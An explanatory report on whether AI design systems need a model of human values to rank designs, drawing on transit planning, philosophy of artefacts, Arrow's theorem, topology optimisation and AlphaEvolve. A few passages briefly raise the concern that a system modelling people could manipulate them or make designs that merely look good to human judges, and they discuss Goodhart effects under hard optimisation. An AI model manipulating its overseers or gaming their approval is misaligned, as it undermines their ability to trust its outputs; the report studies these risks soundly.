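# Whether an AI that designs things needs an internal model of human values to judge which design is better

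## The question and the terms it needs

An AI design system is software that proposes designs for something people will use, such as a tool, a building or a bus network, and picks out the ones worth building. To do this it must rank the designs, and the ranking depends in some way on what people want, because a better bus network is better for somebody. This report asks whether the software must therefore contain a model of human values, or whether the standard for ranking can come from outside it, for example from an objective that people write down or from people who look at the designs and choose. The answer matters to engineers because a system with the wrong standard produces the wrong designs. It also matters for AI safety because a good model of what people want can be used to mislead them as well as to please them.

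Writers on AI risk have argued about this since at least 2012, when Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, used Google Maps as a pattern for advanced AI, a tool that displays plans and leaves its user to act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that such a planner would still have to understand what its user wants. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed dividing design work among bounded services under human direction. In the same year Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, gave reasons for caution about building systems that model people at all, illustrating them with an AI system that has to design a new city's mass transit.

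### Generator and evaluator

The transit system is a useful example because it is easy to picture, but people rarely agree on what makes one good. An AI system that designs it has two parts. The generator proposes candidate networks, each a set of routes on the city's street map. The evaluator, which may be a program, a committee of planners, or a program that sends a shortlist to a committee, ranks the candidates by some standard. In practice the two run in a loop. Drexler describes the core of design work as repeated generate-and-test, in which software formulates candidates, simulates them, and scores them against objectives and constraints, including constraints so general that nobody states them.

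The generator determines which designs are considered, but neither it nor a simulator, however accurate, can rank them. *Basics*, an introductory post on the transit planning blog Human Transit, illustrates this with a fictional town that owns 18 buses. One network puts all 18 on the few busy roads, so waits are short and many people ride, but some parts of town have no service. The other runs a route down every street, so everyone lives near a stop, but waits are long and few people ride. Both cost the same to operate. A perfect simulation would predict all of this without showing which network is better. "There is no technical answer," the post concludes, because the choice depends on the town's values. The transit agency DART similarly tells its residents that the right balance between ridership and coverage differs from one community to the next.

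A real city shows how much hangs on the standard. Holliday (2025), in *Applications of deep reinforcement learning to urban transit network design*, redesigned the buses of Laval, a suburb of Montreal with about 430,000 people. His method combines a neural network that proposes routes with an evolutionary search, which keeps the better candidates and alters them again and again. It ranks candidates by a cost, and lower is better:

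cost = α × (passenger cost) + (1 − α) × (operating cost) + (penalty for broken constraints)

Passenger cost is the average trip time and operating cost is the total driving time of all the routes, both rescaled to be comparable. The weight α runs from 0, where only operating cost counts, to 1, where only passenger cost counts. Holliday ran the same method on the same streets and travel data ten times at each of three values of α, and compared the simulated results with the existing network.

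| Weight on passengers (α) | Average trip time, against the existing network | Total route time, against the existing network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% lower | 24% lower |
| 0.5 | 33% lower | 17% lower |
| 1 | 52% lower | 78% higher |

Each row shows a network that is best by its own standard. Compared with the operator's network, the passengers' network halves the average trip but needs more than twice the driving time. The street map and the travel data give no reason to prefer one value of α over another, so somebody has to supply it.

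### Four places where the standard can sit

In Laval, the standard was a specified objective, meaning a score, a test or a set of constraints that people fix in advance. The software can then rank candidates without further human input. Holliday's objective contains other human decisions besides α. Surveyed residents supplied the travel demand, and he followed common practice in the field by adding a five-minute penalty for every change of bus.

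The standard can also stay in people's heads, and they apply it through their choices. The software presents a few good networks, showing the waits, costs and unserved districts for each, and a city council picks one. Drexler favours this approach to advice in general. He argues that people's preferences need not reduce to a consistent formula, so options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk serve them better than a single recommendation. People's choices can also guide the design after the buses start running, when residents ride them or keep driving and planners revise the routes in response.

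A search may produce a million candidates, though, which is too many for people to judge. A third arrangement replaces the people with a learned predictor. Engineers show planners or residents several thousand pairs of bus networks, record which of each pair they prefer, and fit a function, called a preference model, that predicts the choice for pairs nobody has seen. The model covers only one task, so a preference model for bus networks can't be used to judge hospitals.

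The last possibility is a general model of human values, which would represent what people want in every part of life and could be used to rank bus networks, among many other things. Its appeal is that nobody has to think of every criterion beforehand. Suppose a cheap, fast network cut off the cemetery where widows go on Sundays. A good enough general model would count that loss even if nobody had thought to include it, whereas a specified objective would not.

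Working systems mix these. Human Transit advises cities to agree on a percentage split of their service, for instance 60 percent for ridership and 40 percent for coverage. People choose the split, which then becomes part of a specified objective. The question about internal models is how much of the standard has to be inside the machine, and in what form.

### Actual preferences and approval

A standard may capture something other than what people want, wherever it sits. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, which are what they would want on reflection, from the procedures available for finding those preferences out. The definition of actual preferences should also include having full information. The main procedure is approval, which is what people say looks good to them given limited time and knowledge.

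Suppose a resident at a public meeting approves a draft bus map that shows a line running past her door. The map does not show that the bus comes only once an hour. If she had known, she might have preferred to walk ten minutes to a stop where a bus comes every ten minutes. Her approval was sincere but a poor guide to her actual preference.

Council votes and preference models both record approval, since approval is what people can give. People's actual preferences are not recorded anywhere, and even the people who hold them may not have full access to them. For ordinary products, the gap between approval and actual preferences is often small, and experience closes much of it. But Drexler warns that systems that provide what people think they want can still do harm, and compares them to foods that stimulate appetite regardless of health.

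### Goodhart's law

A small gap between a measure and the thing it stands for may do no damage until somebody optimises the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks quality tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure hard. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary economics in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of teaching to the test. A student's exam score reflects what she knows fairly well if she studies the material, but if she studies only past exams, it increasingly reflects her skill at exams.

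*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that produce the effect, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them bear directly on design. In the regressional kind, the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the candidate with the top score owes part of its score to luck or error. In the extremal kind, the search leaves the range in which the correlation held. For example, an estimate of trip times may be accurate for every network a planner has ever drawn but badly wrong for a strange one that no planner would draw, and a powerful search is good at finding strange ones. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the measure works well until it fails.

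Some simple mathematics shows that the law has exceptions and degrees. Let G be the true quality of a design, M its score, and ξ the error in the score, so that M = G + ξ. Optimising hard then means keeping only the designs that score above some cut-off m, and raising m. What happens to the expected quality of the survivors? El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi refined the scheme to four outcomes:

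- No Goodhart effect: the score stays informative and quality rises to its maximum.
- Benign: among the top candidates the score loses its correlation with quality, yet quality still rises to its maximum.
- Weak: quality stalls somewhere below its maximum.
- Strong: quality falls to its minimum.

The outcome depends largely on how the errors are distributed. It is benign if quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error does. The expected quality of the designs that pass a high cut-off m is then roughly m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error, and c the covariance between them. If errors are unrelated to quality (c = 0) and quality has twice the variance of the error, the designers get about two thirds of the quality that the score indicates, and raising the cut-off further still improves the designs they select.

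Errors are heavy-tailed when enormous ones are rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. If the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors fall on the worst designs, a very high score is mostly a sign of a very large error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, expected quality falls towards zero as the cut-off rises. A city observes only the score, not G or ξ, so it cannot easily tell which of these cases it is in.

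### Facts about people, what they value, and serving it

A "human model" is any representation, inside the system, of how people think, behave, judge or choose. The term can cause confusion because it also covers knowledge of people that has little to do with their values. A transit designer, for example, needs to know people's body size to set the width of seats and doors, and their walking speed to estimate how long they take to reach a stop. These are physical facts, like axle loads. A model of human values represents what people value, such as how much extra walking a rider would accept for a shorter wait, either for one task or in general.

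Even a plain specified objective can contain a small model of people, so the distinction between the two is not perfectly clean. Holliday's five-minute penalty for a change of bus stands partly for time spent waiting, which is a fact, and partly for the inconvenience passengers feel even when the wait is short, which is a preference expressed as a number. He also assumes in his cost function that every passenger takes the quickest route available, which is a model of how people choose, though a much smaller one than a general model of human values.

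Representing human values is also different from being motivated by them. A system may correctly represent that riders hate long waits and still choose the network with the longest waits because its objective counts only fuel. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with accurate models of people is only a short step from one that uses those models to manipulate them. A system can also pursue what people value without representing why they value it. At α = 1, Holliday's software halved the average simulated trip time, though it has no representation of why anyone would want to arrive sooner.

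### Three senses of "needs"

The word "needs" is also ambiguous. It can mean that it is logically impossible for a system to rank designs without a model of human values. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and the Laval software is a candidate if a standard that people supply from outside the system is enough.

"Needs" can mean that the model is required for good performance. Whether it is required is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with the product. A model of human values would add little to the design of a steel bracket that must carry a given load at the least weight, but a great deal to the design of a public square, where much of what people care about would never make it onto a list of requirements. Kumar and Garrabrant grant that explicit specifications usually omit things that people care about.

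"Needs" can also mean that the model is desirable for safety. The worry about omissions is a reason to want one, since a designer with no grasp of what people mind may do damage nobody thought to forbid. But the model also makes audits less reliable, because human judges' approval is weaker evidence that a design is good if the system had a model of what looks good to them.

The answers can differ without contradiction. A car can move without a powerful engine, cannot win races without one, and may be safer to drive if it has none. Arguments about AI designers go wrong when they switch between senses of "need". For example, a cost function can rank bus networks perfectly well. This bears on logical necessity, but it doesn't follow that a model of values would add nothing to the designs. Similarly, the fact that written objectives leave things out bears on performance, but it doesn't imply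 that no machine could judge a design without understanding human values.

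## What makes one design better than another

Holliday's cost function ranked bus networks for Laval although it contained almost nothing about people. Even so, there is a tempting argument that no system could rank designs correctly without a model of human values:

1. One design is better than another only relative to some purpose and, where purposes conflict, to some trade-off between them.
2. Purposes and trade-offs come from what people value.
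3. To rank designs correctly, an evaluator must apply the standard that those purposes and trade-offs make up.
4. To apply a standard that comes from human values, a system must represent human values.

If all four claims were true, every evaluator that ranks designs correctly would contain a model of human values. The first three are true or nearly so, though philosophers disagree about the details. The fourth is false, and the argument fails without it.

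### "Good" depends on its noun

The best-known defence of the idea that nothing is simply good or better comes from the British philosopher Peter Geach, whose *Good and Evil* (1956) divides adjectives into two sorts. A predicative adjective can be separated from its noun. A red car is a car and it is red, and two people can establish these facts separately. If one sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could never learn in this way that it is a good car, because nobody can see that a thing is good before knowing what kind of thing it is. Geach therefore calls "good" an attributive adjective. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is not a big animal.

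No one description fits all good things, but that doesn't make "good" vague or ambiguous. Geach compares it to "the square of". Multiplying by the same number won't square every number, yet each number has exactly one square. Similarly, the meaning of "knife" determines what a good knife is. An evaluator therefore needs a standard for each kind of thing it ranks, and there is no general property of goodness for it to detect.

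Some nouns are too general to set a standard for what counts as good. Geach gives "thing" and "event" as examples. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good event, although it was clearly a bad thing to happen to a living organism. Similarly, a city choosing between a new bus network and a new library can't judge which is the better thing until somebody supplies a more specific noun, such as "use of this year's budget", and says what the budget is for.

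### Whether function alone settles what is good

Geach thought that once we know what a noun means, the standards for judging a thing good of its kind do not depend on people's tastes. Somebody who cared nothing for cricket but understood the game could explain what makes a good batting wicket, whatever cricket fans like. For artefacts, the standards come largely from the purpose included in the noun's meaning. Somebody who has heard of hygrometers but doesn't know that they measure humidity, Geach argues, does not really know what "hygrometer" means, and so can't know what a good one is.

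Judith Jarvis Thomson built a general account on this idea in her book *Normativity* (2008). Turp (2016), in *Goodness*, lists her with Philippa Foot and Richard Kraut among the philosophers who took up Geach's distinction. Thomson calls a kind "goodness-fixing" if being a thing of that kind sets the standard for being a good one. Toasters are such a kind, because anyone who knows what a toaster is knows roughly what it has to do well. There is no such thing as being good as a pebble, so pebbles are not a goodness-fixing kind, though a particular pebble may be good for skimming across a pond.

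John Rawls gave wants a larger role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he defined a good watch as one that has, to a higher degree than the average watch, the properties it is rational to want in a watch, given what people use watches for. He then adapted the definition to individuals, so that a watch is good for a particular person if it has the properties it is rational for her to want, given her circumstances, abilities and plan of life. A diver and a nurse can therefore agree completely about what watches are for and still be right to choose different ones.

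In *The normativity of artefacts*, Franssen (2006) analyses the goodness of an artefact as a reason for action. To call something a good drill is to say that it has features that give anyone who wants a hole drilled a reason to use it. Franssen adds that the circumstances must be right and that the user must have the necessary abilities and know how to use the thing, since a good car gives a twelve-year-old no reason to drive to school.

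On this account, calling something "a good knife" assumes that users judge knives by the same criteria. Often they do, but Franssen describes an exception involving saws. Do-it-yourselfers who cut gypsum blocks for interior walls are advised to use a cheap or worn saw, because the work ruins the blade. For them, such a saw is better than a new one. A person rich enough to buy a new saw every day would disagree, and would be right to, because the new saw cuts better and he doesn't mind ruining it. Both people have the same function in mind, so the function can't explain their disagreement.

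Geach and Thomson thus base the standard mainly on the kind of thing being judged, while Rawls and Franssen base more of it on the people who use the thing. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, raised a separate objection, that function is too narrow a basis. He criticised Franssen and his colleagues for reducing the human side of an artefact to its use for practical ends.

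This dispute matters little for simple tools, but it matters more for a bus network. Everybody agrees that a bus network is for carrying people, but the meaning of "bus network" doesn't settle whether Human Transit's fictional town should favour ridership or coverage. Franssen notes that large systems have no single user and no single form of use, and leaves them aside. The function rules out some networks as bad, such as one whose buses never meet the trains they are supposed to meet. It doesn't determine how to rank the networks that work, which are the ones a city has to choose between.

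A thing can also be good of its kind and bad for the world. Geach remarks that to call a man a good burglar is not to commend him. Franssen similarly says that the wrongness of killing one's neighbour has nothing to do with the quality of the knife. He allows that some artefacts also have moral value, and gives the example of unleaded petrol, which is morally better than leaded petrol whatever a particular driver wants. That complicates the claim that standards come from what people value. If some moral reasons hold regardless of anyone's desires, then part of the standard for a bus network, such as not endangering cyclists, may not come from human wants. People still have to recognise the reason and build it into the standard, because it doesn't come from the street map or the simulator either.

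### Applying a standard without representing its source

The claim that an evaluator must apply the right standard needs a small qualification. The engineers need the ranking to be right, and two different rules can produce the same ranking. If every network on the list has the same number of buses, minimising cost per bus gives the same ranking as minimising total cost.

The argument fails because a standard can be applied without representing where it came from. Machinists check drilled holes with a go/no-go gauge, a steel plug that is slightly thinner at one end than at the other. A hole passes if the thin end fits and the thick end doesn't. The limits come from human purposes. Perhaps an engineer wanted the axle in that hole to turn freely without rattling, because passengers dislike noise and the operator dislikes repairs. The gauge contains no representation of these purposes, but it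 still separates good holes from bad ones, and it would do so just as well if the machinist had never heard of the passengers.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees is in the same state whether it is keeping a family comfortable or keeping orchids alive in an empty greenhouse, so nothing inside it represents the family's preferences as preferences. A person who knows who set the dial, and why, can infer a preference from it. The gauge's two diameters likewise encode what the engineer wanted, so one could argue that the gauge represents human values in a very thin way, and the same could be said of the weight α in Holliday's cost function. But if such settings count as models of human values, it is true but trivial that every evaluator contains one, and this gives engineers no reason to build anything more elaborate than a dial.

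Another reply is that gauges and thermostats don't judge anything, because judging one design better than another means having reasons for the verdict, and Franssen holds that only people act for reasons. If so, the machinist judges the hole, and the gauge is a tool for judging it. But a city that wants a good bus network only needs a program that ranks the better networks higher, even if the program has no reasons for its ranking.

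The strongest objection is that conditions change. Suppose the factory switches to a softer steel, so that the old limits let the axle work loose. The gauge will keep passing the holes, but a machinist who knew what the limits were for might notice the problem. Knowing where a standard came from can therefore improve performance, but that doesn't show that ranking designs without this knowledge is impossible.

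The argument still shows that somebody has to supply the standard. They may write it down, apply it themselves when they choose between designs, or make many choices from which software can estimate how they weigh the criteria. Part of the ranking needs surprisingly little input from them, so the rest of this section works out how much they have to supply.

### How far a ranking can go without weights

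Suppose a city is choosing among three transit networks that cost the same to run. It cares about average trip time and step-free access, which is the percentage of stops where a person in a wheelchair can board.

| Network | Average trip | Step-free stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 minutes | 92% |
| B | 34 minutes | 88% |
| C | 28 minutes | 70% |

Network A is both faster and more accessible than B. A therefore has Pareto dominance over B, which means it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. People who want short trips and accessible stops have no reason to choose B, so an evaluator can discard it without knowing how much they care about each.

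In Laval, Holliday's networks for α = 0 and α = 0.5 both dominate the existing network on trip time and driving time, so no weighting of passengers against operator would make the existing one better. His network for α = 1 doesn't dominate the existing one, because its trips are faster but require more driving.

Dominance looks free of values, but it depends on the list of criteria, and choosing the list was already a value judgement. Suppose B is the only one of the three networks that stops at the hospital. If the city adds hospital access to the list, A no longer dominates B. Somebody also decided that step-free access should be a percentage of stops and not a percentage of wheelchair users who live near one, and these measures can rank the same two networks in opposite orders. (Criteria can carry people's biases with them, too.)

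Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of criteria grows. If each of two designs is equally likely to be ahead on each of n criteria, independently of the others and with no ties, the chance that one design dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That chance is one half with two criteria and 1 in 512 with ten. Real criteria are not independent, and when they conflict, as speed and coverage do, dominance is even rarer. If a city adds every concern to the list, dominance will usually rule out very few candidates.

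### What a weight adds

Between A and C, dominance is silent. C saves three minutes on the average trip and loses 22 percentage points of access. To rank them, the city needs a trade-off weight, which says how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another. Let w be the number of points of access that one minute is worth. A simple weighted score is then

score = (percentage of step-free stops) − w × (average trip in minutes)

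A scores 92 − 31w and C scores 70 − 28w. C scores higher than A when 70 − 28w > 92 − 31w, or 3w > 22, which means a minute saved must be worth more than about 7.3 points of access. The same calculation for B and C gives 6w > 18, so C scores higher than B when a minute is worth more than 3 points.

| Points of access that one minute is worth | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 | A, B, C |
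| Between 3 and 7.3 | A, C, B |
| More than 7.3 | C, A, B |

A stays above B in every row, as it must. The city doesn't need to know w exactly. If the council is sure that a minute is worth between 1 and 6 points, A wins, and arguing further about the precise figure would waste its time. If the plausible values run from 5 to 10, the choice depends on the weight, and simulating trip times more accurately will hardly help.

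Choosing the form of the score also involves a judgement. In a weighted sum, a minute is worth the same number of points whatever the city's starting point. Imagine a fourth network, D, with 30-minute trips and 80 percent access. None of the others dominates it. D beats A only if w is above 12, and beats C only if w is below 5. No weight satisfies both, so a weighted sum can never put D first. A council might still reasonably prefer D, for instance because access below 80 percent would leave whole districts unusable for some residents, and it wants the fastest network that avoids this. A weighted sum can't represent that preference, so the council would do better to write the 80 percent minimum into the objective as a constraint.

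### Arrow's theorem and the combining of criteria

Choosing a weight is awkward, since it forces a council to say in public how much access it would give up for speed. A method that needed no weights would be welcome. Engineers could rank the candidates on each criterion separately and then combine the rankings by some fair rule, much as an election combines the rankings of voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem in 1950 that stands in the way. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, no method can combine the preferences of two or more people over three or more alternatives and satisfy "five seemingly plausible axioms". These are the conditions:

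- The combined ranking covers all the options and is consistent: if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- The method works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If everybody ranks A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what else is on the list. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
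- Nobody is a dictator, whose ranking prevails whatever the others think.

Arrow's theorem seems to apply to design if we replace people with criteria. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, gives an example with four designs of increasing power, ranked on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Three of them are enough to show the problem. Call the weakest A, the second-weakest B and the strongest C. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on weight, B, C, A on power-to-weight, and C, A, B on cost. Suppose engineers prefer whichever design is ahead on most criteria. Then they prefer A to B because of weight and cost, B to C because of weight and power-to-weight, and C to A because of power-to-weight and cost. The ranking is circular, so none of the three is best.

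Engineers have argued for decades about how much this matters. George Hazelrigg opened the dispute in 1996 by claiming that popular methods for turning customers' wishes into design targets are logically inconsistent. He argued that a group of customers has no overall satisfaction that anyone could maximise. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem applies only indirectly to engineering. They disagreed partly because Hazelrigg had in mind combining different people's preferences, whereas Scott and Antonsson held that a design decision combines engineering criteria, however many people take part. In 2005 Franssen answered that the two problems have the same structure, so the theorem covers both.

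One of Scott and Antonsson's two main reasons for thinking that criteria differ from voters is that engineering criteria are orderly. For nearly all of them, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Rankings are called single-peaked if we can arrange the options along one line so that every ranking rises to a peak and falls away on either side. Majority voting over such rankings never produces a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, at least with an odd number of voters. But Gaertner points out that criteria can each be orderly without being single-peaked together. In his example, less weight, more power-to-weight and less cost are better, yet no single line makes all three rankings single-peaked.

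The other reason is more important because the whole dispute depends on it. Design methods compare degrees of preference across criteria, which Arrow's framework does not allow because it admits only rankings. In the transit example, a method of the kind Arrow considered would receive the order C, A, B for speed and the order A, B, C for access. These rankings omit the facts that C is three minutes faster than A and has 22 points less access.

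Better measurement alone does not solve this problem. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler in 1977, and Aanund Hylland in 1980, extended the impossibility to methods that use the size of differences on each person's own scale but cannot compare one scale with another. We already know trip times to the minute and access to the percentage point, and we still can't rank A against C. We also need an exchange rate between the scales, which is w. Once the city has fixed w, the weighted score gives a complete and consistent ranking, neither criterion dictates the result, and the order of A and C does not depend on B. Arrow's theorem does not apply to the weighted score because the score uses information that his framework leaves out.

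Scott and Antonsson are right that a design team with an exchange rate between its criteria can combine them. Franssen is right that a team without one faces Arrow's problem in full. He also argued in 2005 that the standard theory for finding exchange rates doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that somebody already has an overall ranking in mind. The theory starts from preferences between whole designs and works back to the value of each attribute. It can therefore make a council's trade-offs explicit only if the council already has some.

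There may also be no exchange rate between criteria. A bridge that is too weak will fall down, and no saving in cost makes up for that, so strength and cost can be traded only within a limited range. Some people also refuse to trade certain values at all. Psychologists call these protected or sacred values, and access for disabled people could well be one. A resident who sees access this way would be offended to be asked how many minutes a point of it is worth. An evaluator can respect her view by treating access as a constraint, which gives it priority over other criteria until it reaches a certain level.

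Another way around the theorem is to give up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a Borda count, each option earns points for its place in each ranking, with none for last place, one for second-to-last and so on. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, showed that a chart many designers use to compare options two at a time gives the same results as a Borda count. They concede that losing independence is devastating in theory, but doubt it does as much damage in practice.

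The transit example is a reason for more caution. With A, B and C on the list, A earns three points, C earns two and B earns one, so A wins. If the planners remove B, which nobody would build, A and C tie. If they instead replace B with E, a network with 29-minute trips and 60 percent access, C wins by three points to two. Nobody would build E either, and C dominates it. The choice of which bad network to list can therefore decide the winner, and in an automated design system the generator draws up the list.

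Gaertner mentions a less drastic remedy, which he developed with Nicolas Wüthrich in 2016. Judges grade each option on each criterion, using the same set of grades throughout. If "good" means the same for speed as for access, the grades are comparable and the method can combine them. A person still has to decide whether 70 percent access is good or poor, so human judgment now enters through the grades instead of the weight.

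Hazelrigg's worry about groups remains even after each person has their own weight. A commuter may think a minute is worth 15 points of access, and a wheelchair user may think it is worth none. This disagreement is harmless in the small example, because every possible weight produces one of the three rankings in the table above, and all three are single-peaked if we arrange the networks in the order B, A, C. A majority vote therefore can't produce a cycle, and C wins if more than half of the residents think a minute is worth more than 7.3 points. Once the residents also care about fares and crowding, their rankings may not be single-peaked in any arrangement, and a vote may produce no consistent order. The council then has to decide whose trade-offs the evaluator will use.

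## Judging by an objective that people write down

Once a council has decided whose trade-offs count, it can write them into a formula and have a program rank the designs. Engineers have worked like this for decades. Some of the resulting designs beat anything people had made by hand, although the scoring programs contained no description of people. The method has also failed, sometimes badly, and the failures show where it depended on human judgment.

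### Topology optimisation

Topology optimisation is a method for deciding where a mechanical part should be solid and where it should be empty. Take a bracket that holds up a seat on a city bus. An engineer specifies the block of space the bracket may occupy, the points where it bolts to the bus, the force with which the seat presses on it, and the amount of metal it may use. The software then looks for the stiffest bracket that meets these conditions:

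minimise c(x) = UᵀK(x)U, subject to K(x)U = F and a limit on total volume

It works in a loop:

1. The software divides the block into thousands of small elements and gives each a density x between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The list of densities is the design.
2. It simulates the loaded bracket by solving K(x)U = F. Here F lists the forces, U lists how far each point of the bracket moves, and K(x) is the stiffness matrix, which relates the two and depends on the densities.
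3. It computes the compliance c(x). Because K(x)U = F, this is just each force multiplied by the distance its point moves, added up. A stiff bracket hardly moves, so low compliance is good.
4. It computes the sensitivities, which are the rates at which c changes as each element gets denser.
5. It shifts material to the elements where it does the most good, keeps the total within the volume limit, and returns to the simulation. It stops when the densities hardly change.

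The sensitivities make the method practical. Trying out a change to each element separately would take thousands of simulations per round. But the forces stay the same when a density changes, so any change in K has to be offset by a change in U, and a few lines of calculus give

∂c/∂x = −Uᵀ(∂K/∂x)U

for the density x of any one element. The simulation has already produced U, so all the sensitivities come almost free.

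The calculation for a rod hanging from a ceiling is simple enough to do by hand. The rod's upper half has thickness x₁ and its lower half x₂. One weight hangs from its middle and an equal weight from its bottom end, so the upper half bears two weights and the lower half bears one. In suitable units the compliance is 4/x₁ + 1/x₂. The metal available is x₁ + x₂ = 1.2. If both halves start at 0.6, the compliance is 8.3. The sensitivities are −4/x₁² = −11.1 and −1/x₂² = −2.8, so adding a little metal to the upper half lowers the compliance four times as much as adding it to the lower half. The software moves metal upwards until the two sensitivities are equal, at x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.4. The compliance is then 7.5, the lowest possible with this much metal.

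Programs used in practice add two corrections. No factory can make half-dense steel, so the programs typically multiply an element's stiffness by the cube of its density. An element of density 0.5 then uses half the metal of a full one but has only an eighth of the stiffness, which pushes the search towards elements that are full or empty. The programs also use a filter to average neighbouring elements. *Topology Optimization via Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2022) explains that without a filter, the software tends to produce checkerboards of alternating solid and empty elements. The search favours checkerboards because a coarse simulation overestimates their stiffness.

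No term in the topology optimization loop refers to people. *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (2020) fits the whole loop into 99 lines, with inputs such as grid size, permitted volume fraction and filter radius. But people made every choice that matters. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) lists what engineers have to supply: the objective, the loads, the fixed points, the material behaviour, and the limits on shape and manufacture. It adds that the results are so sensitive to these choices that engineers often have to reformulate the problem and run it again.

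Somebody decided how heavy a passenger the bus seat's bracket must bear, and whether to allow for teenagers who stand on the seat. If an engineer forgets the weight at the middle of the rod, the software will correctly solve the wrong problem and make both halves equally thick. The volume limit also reflects a judgement about what metal and fuel are worth. In the rod, both sensitivities end at −6.25, so a little more metal would cut the compliance by 6.25 units per unit of metal. The engineer implicitly chose that exchange rate by setting the limit at 1.2. Maximising stiffness is also a choice, since a seat that gives way gradually may protect a passenger in a crash better than the stiffest possible one.

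### An antenna that a program designed

The requirements for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission changed halfway through the work, which seldom happens with a bracket. The mission launched three small satellites, each about half a metre across, on 22 March 2006. An evolutionary search like the one in Holliday's method for Laval produced one of their antennas, which looked like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who built the antenna, say it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

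The mission's requirements were easy to put into numbers. The antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide and weigh less than 165 grams. Its gain, which is the strength of its signal in a given direction, had to reach a minimum at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees off its axis. There was also a ceiling on the standing wave ratio (VSWR), which measures how much power reflects back from the antenna instead of leaving it. The program simulated each candidate and computed

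F = (VSWR score) × (gain error) × (number of directions with too little gain, rescaled)

The design with the lowest F was judged best. The VSWR score heavily penalized designs that broke the limits, penalized designs just inside them less, and did not penalize designs with a VSWR below 1.1, because the mission did not need further improvement.

The first winning antenna met all the original requirements. While it was going through flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also needed some signal at angles within 40 degrees of its axis. The symmetry of its four identical arms left a blind spot directly along the axis, but its score on F had not changed. People noticed the problem, restricted the search to antennas with a single arm, and rewrote F.

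The new gain term shows how much judgement a formula can include. For most angles it set a target of 2 decibels and a floor of 0. A design lost one point for each decibel between the target and the floor, and three points for each decibel below the floor. A design with a gain of −1 therefore lost 2 + 3 = 5 points. The program then multiplied the points by a weight for the angle. In the higher of the two frequency bands, the weight was 4 at 70 degrees and 0.4 at 20 degrees, so the penalty for that gain was 20 points at 70 degrees and 2 at 20 degrees. The engineers also replaced the count of weak directions with a measure of how smooth the signal was around the satellite, because the satellite would spin about 40 times a minute.

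The new antenna took less than a month. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two conventional antennas designed by a contractor reached 38 percent efficiency, two evolved antennas reached 93 percent, and one of each reached 80 percent. This is a single comparison by the team that built the evolved antennas, but tests in a NASA chamber confirmed that the new antenna met the requirements. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, reports that the first round used two algorithms with different scoring formulas, and that NASA built the best antenna from each. So engineers still had to decide how much each kind of shortfall should count, because the requirements did not dictate one formula.

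### AlphaEvolve and what followed it

The antenna program altered its designs largely at random. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to alter designs, which in this case are computer programs. The models read earlier programs along with their scores and propose changes to the code. An evaluation function that the user has written then runs each new program and returns one or more numbers. For example, if the user wants the largest network of points with a certain property, the function checks that the property holds and returns the size of the network.

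AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method uses 64. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and for 56 years nobody had improved on that with a method that, like his, also extends to larger tables. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of them and beat it in about 20 percent. AIwire (2025) relayed DeepMind's claim that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had steadily recovered about 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

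The mathematical results are the cleanest case of a written objective. A multiplication method either gives the right product or it doesn't, and its steps can be counted. In the notation used earlier for Goodhart's law, the score M equals the quality G, so there is no error ξ for a search to exploit. Rounding errors could reintroduce ξ, so Novikov and colleagues rounded the candidate solutions to whole and half numbers before checking them. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used the system to tighten a bound on how fast the work of multiplication must grow with the size of the tables. It goes further and rechecks the final answer in exact fractions.

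AlphaEvolve shows that a design system's evaluator can work without a model of humans. It doesn't show that the whole system can, because its generator is a language model trained on what people write. But the evaluator can also optionally use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to write into a function, such as the simplicity of a program.

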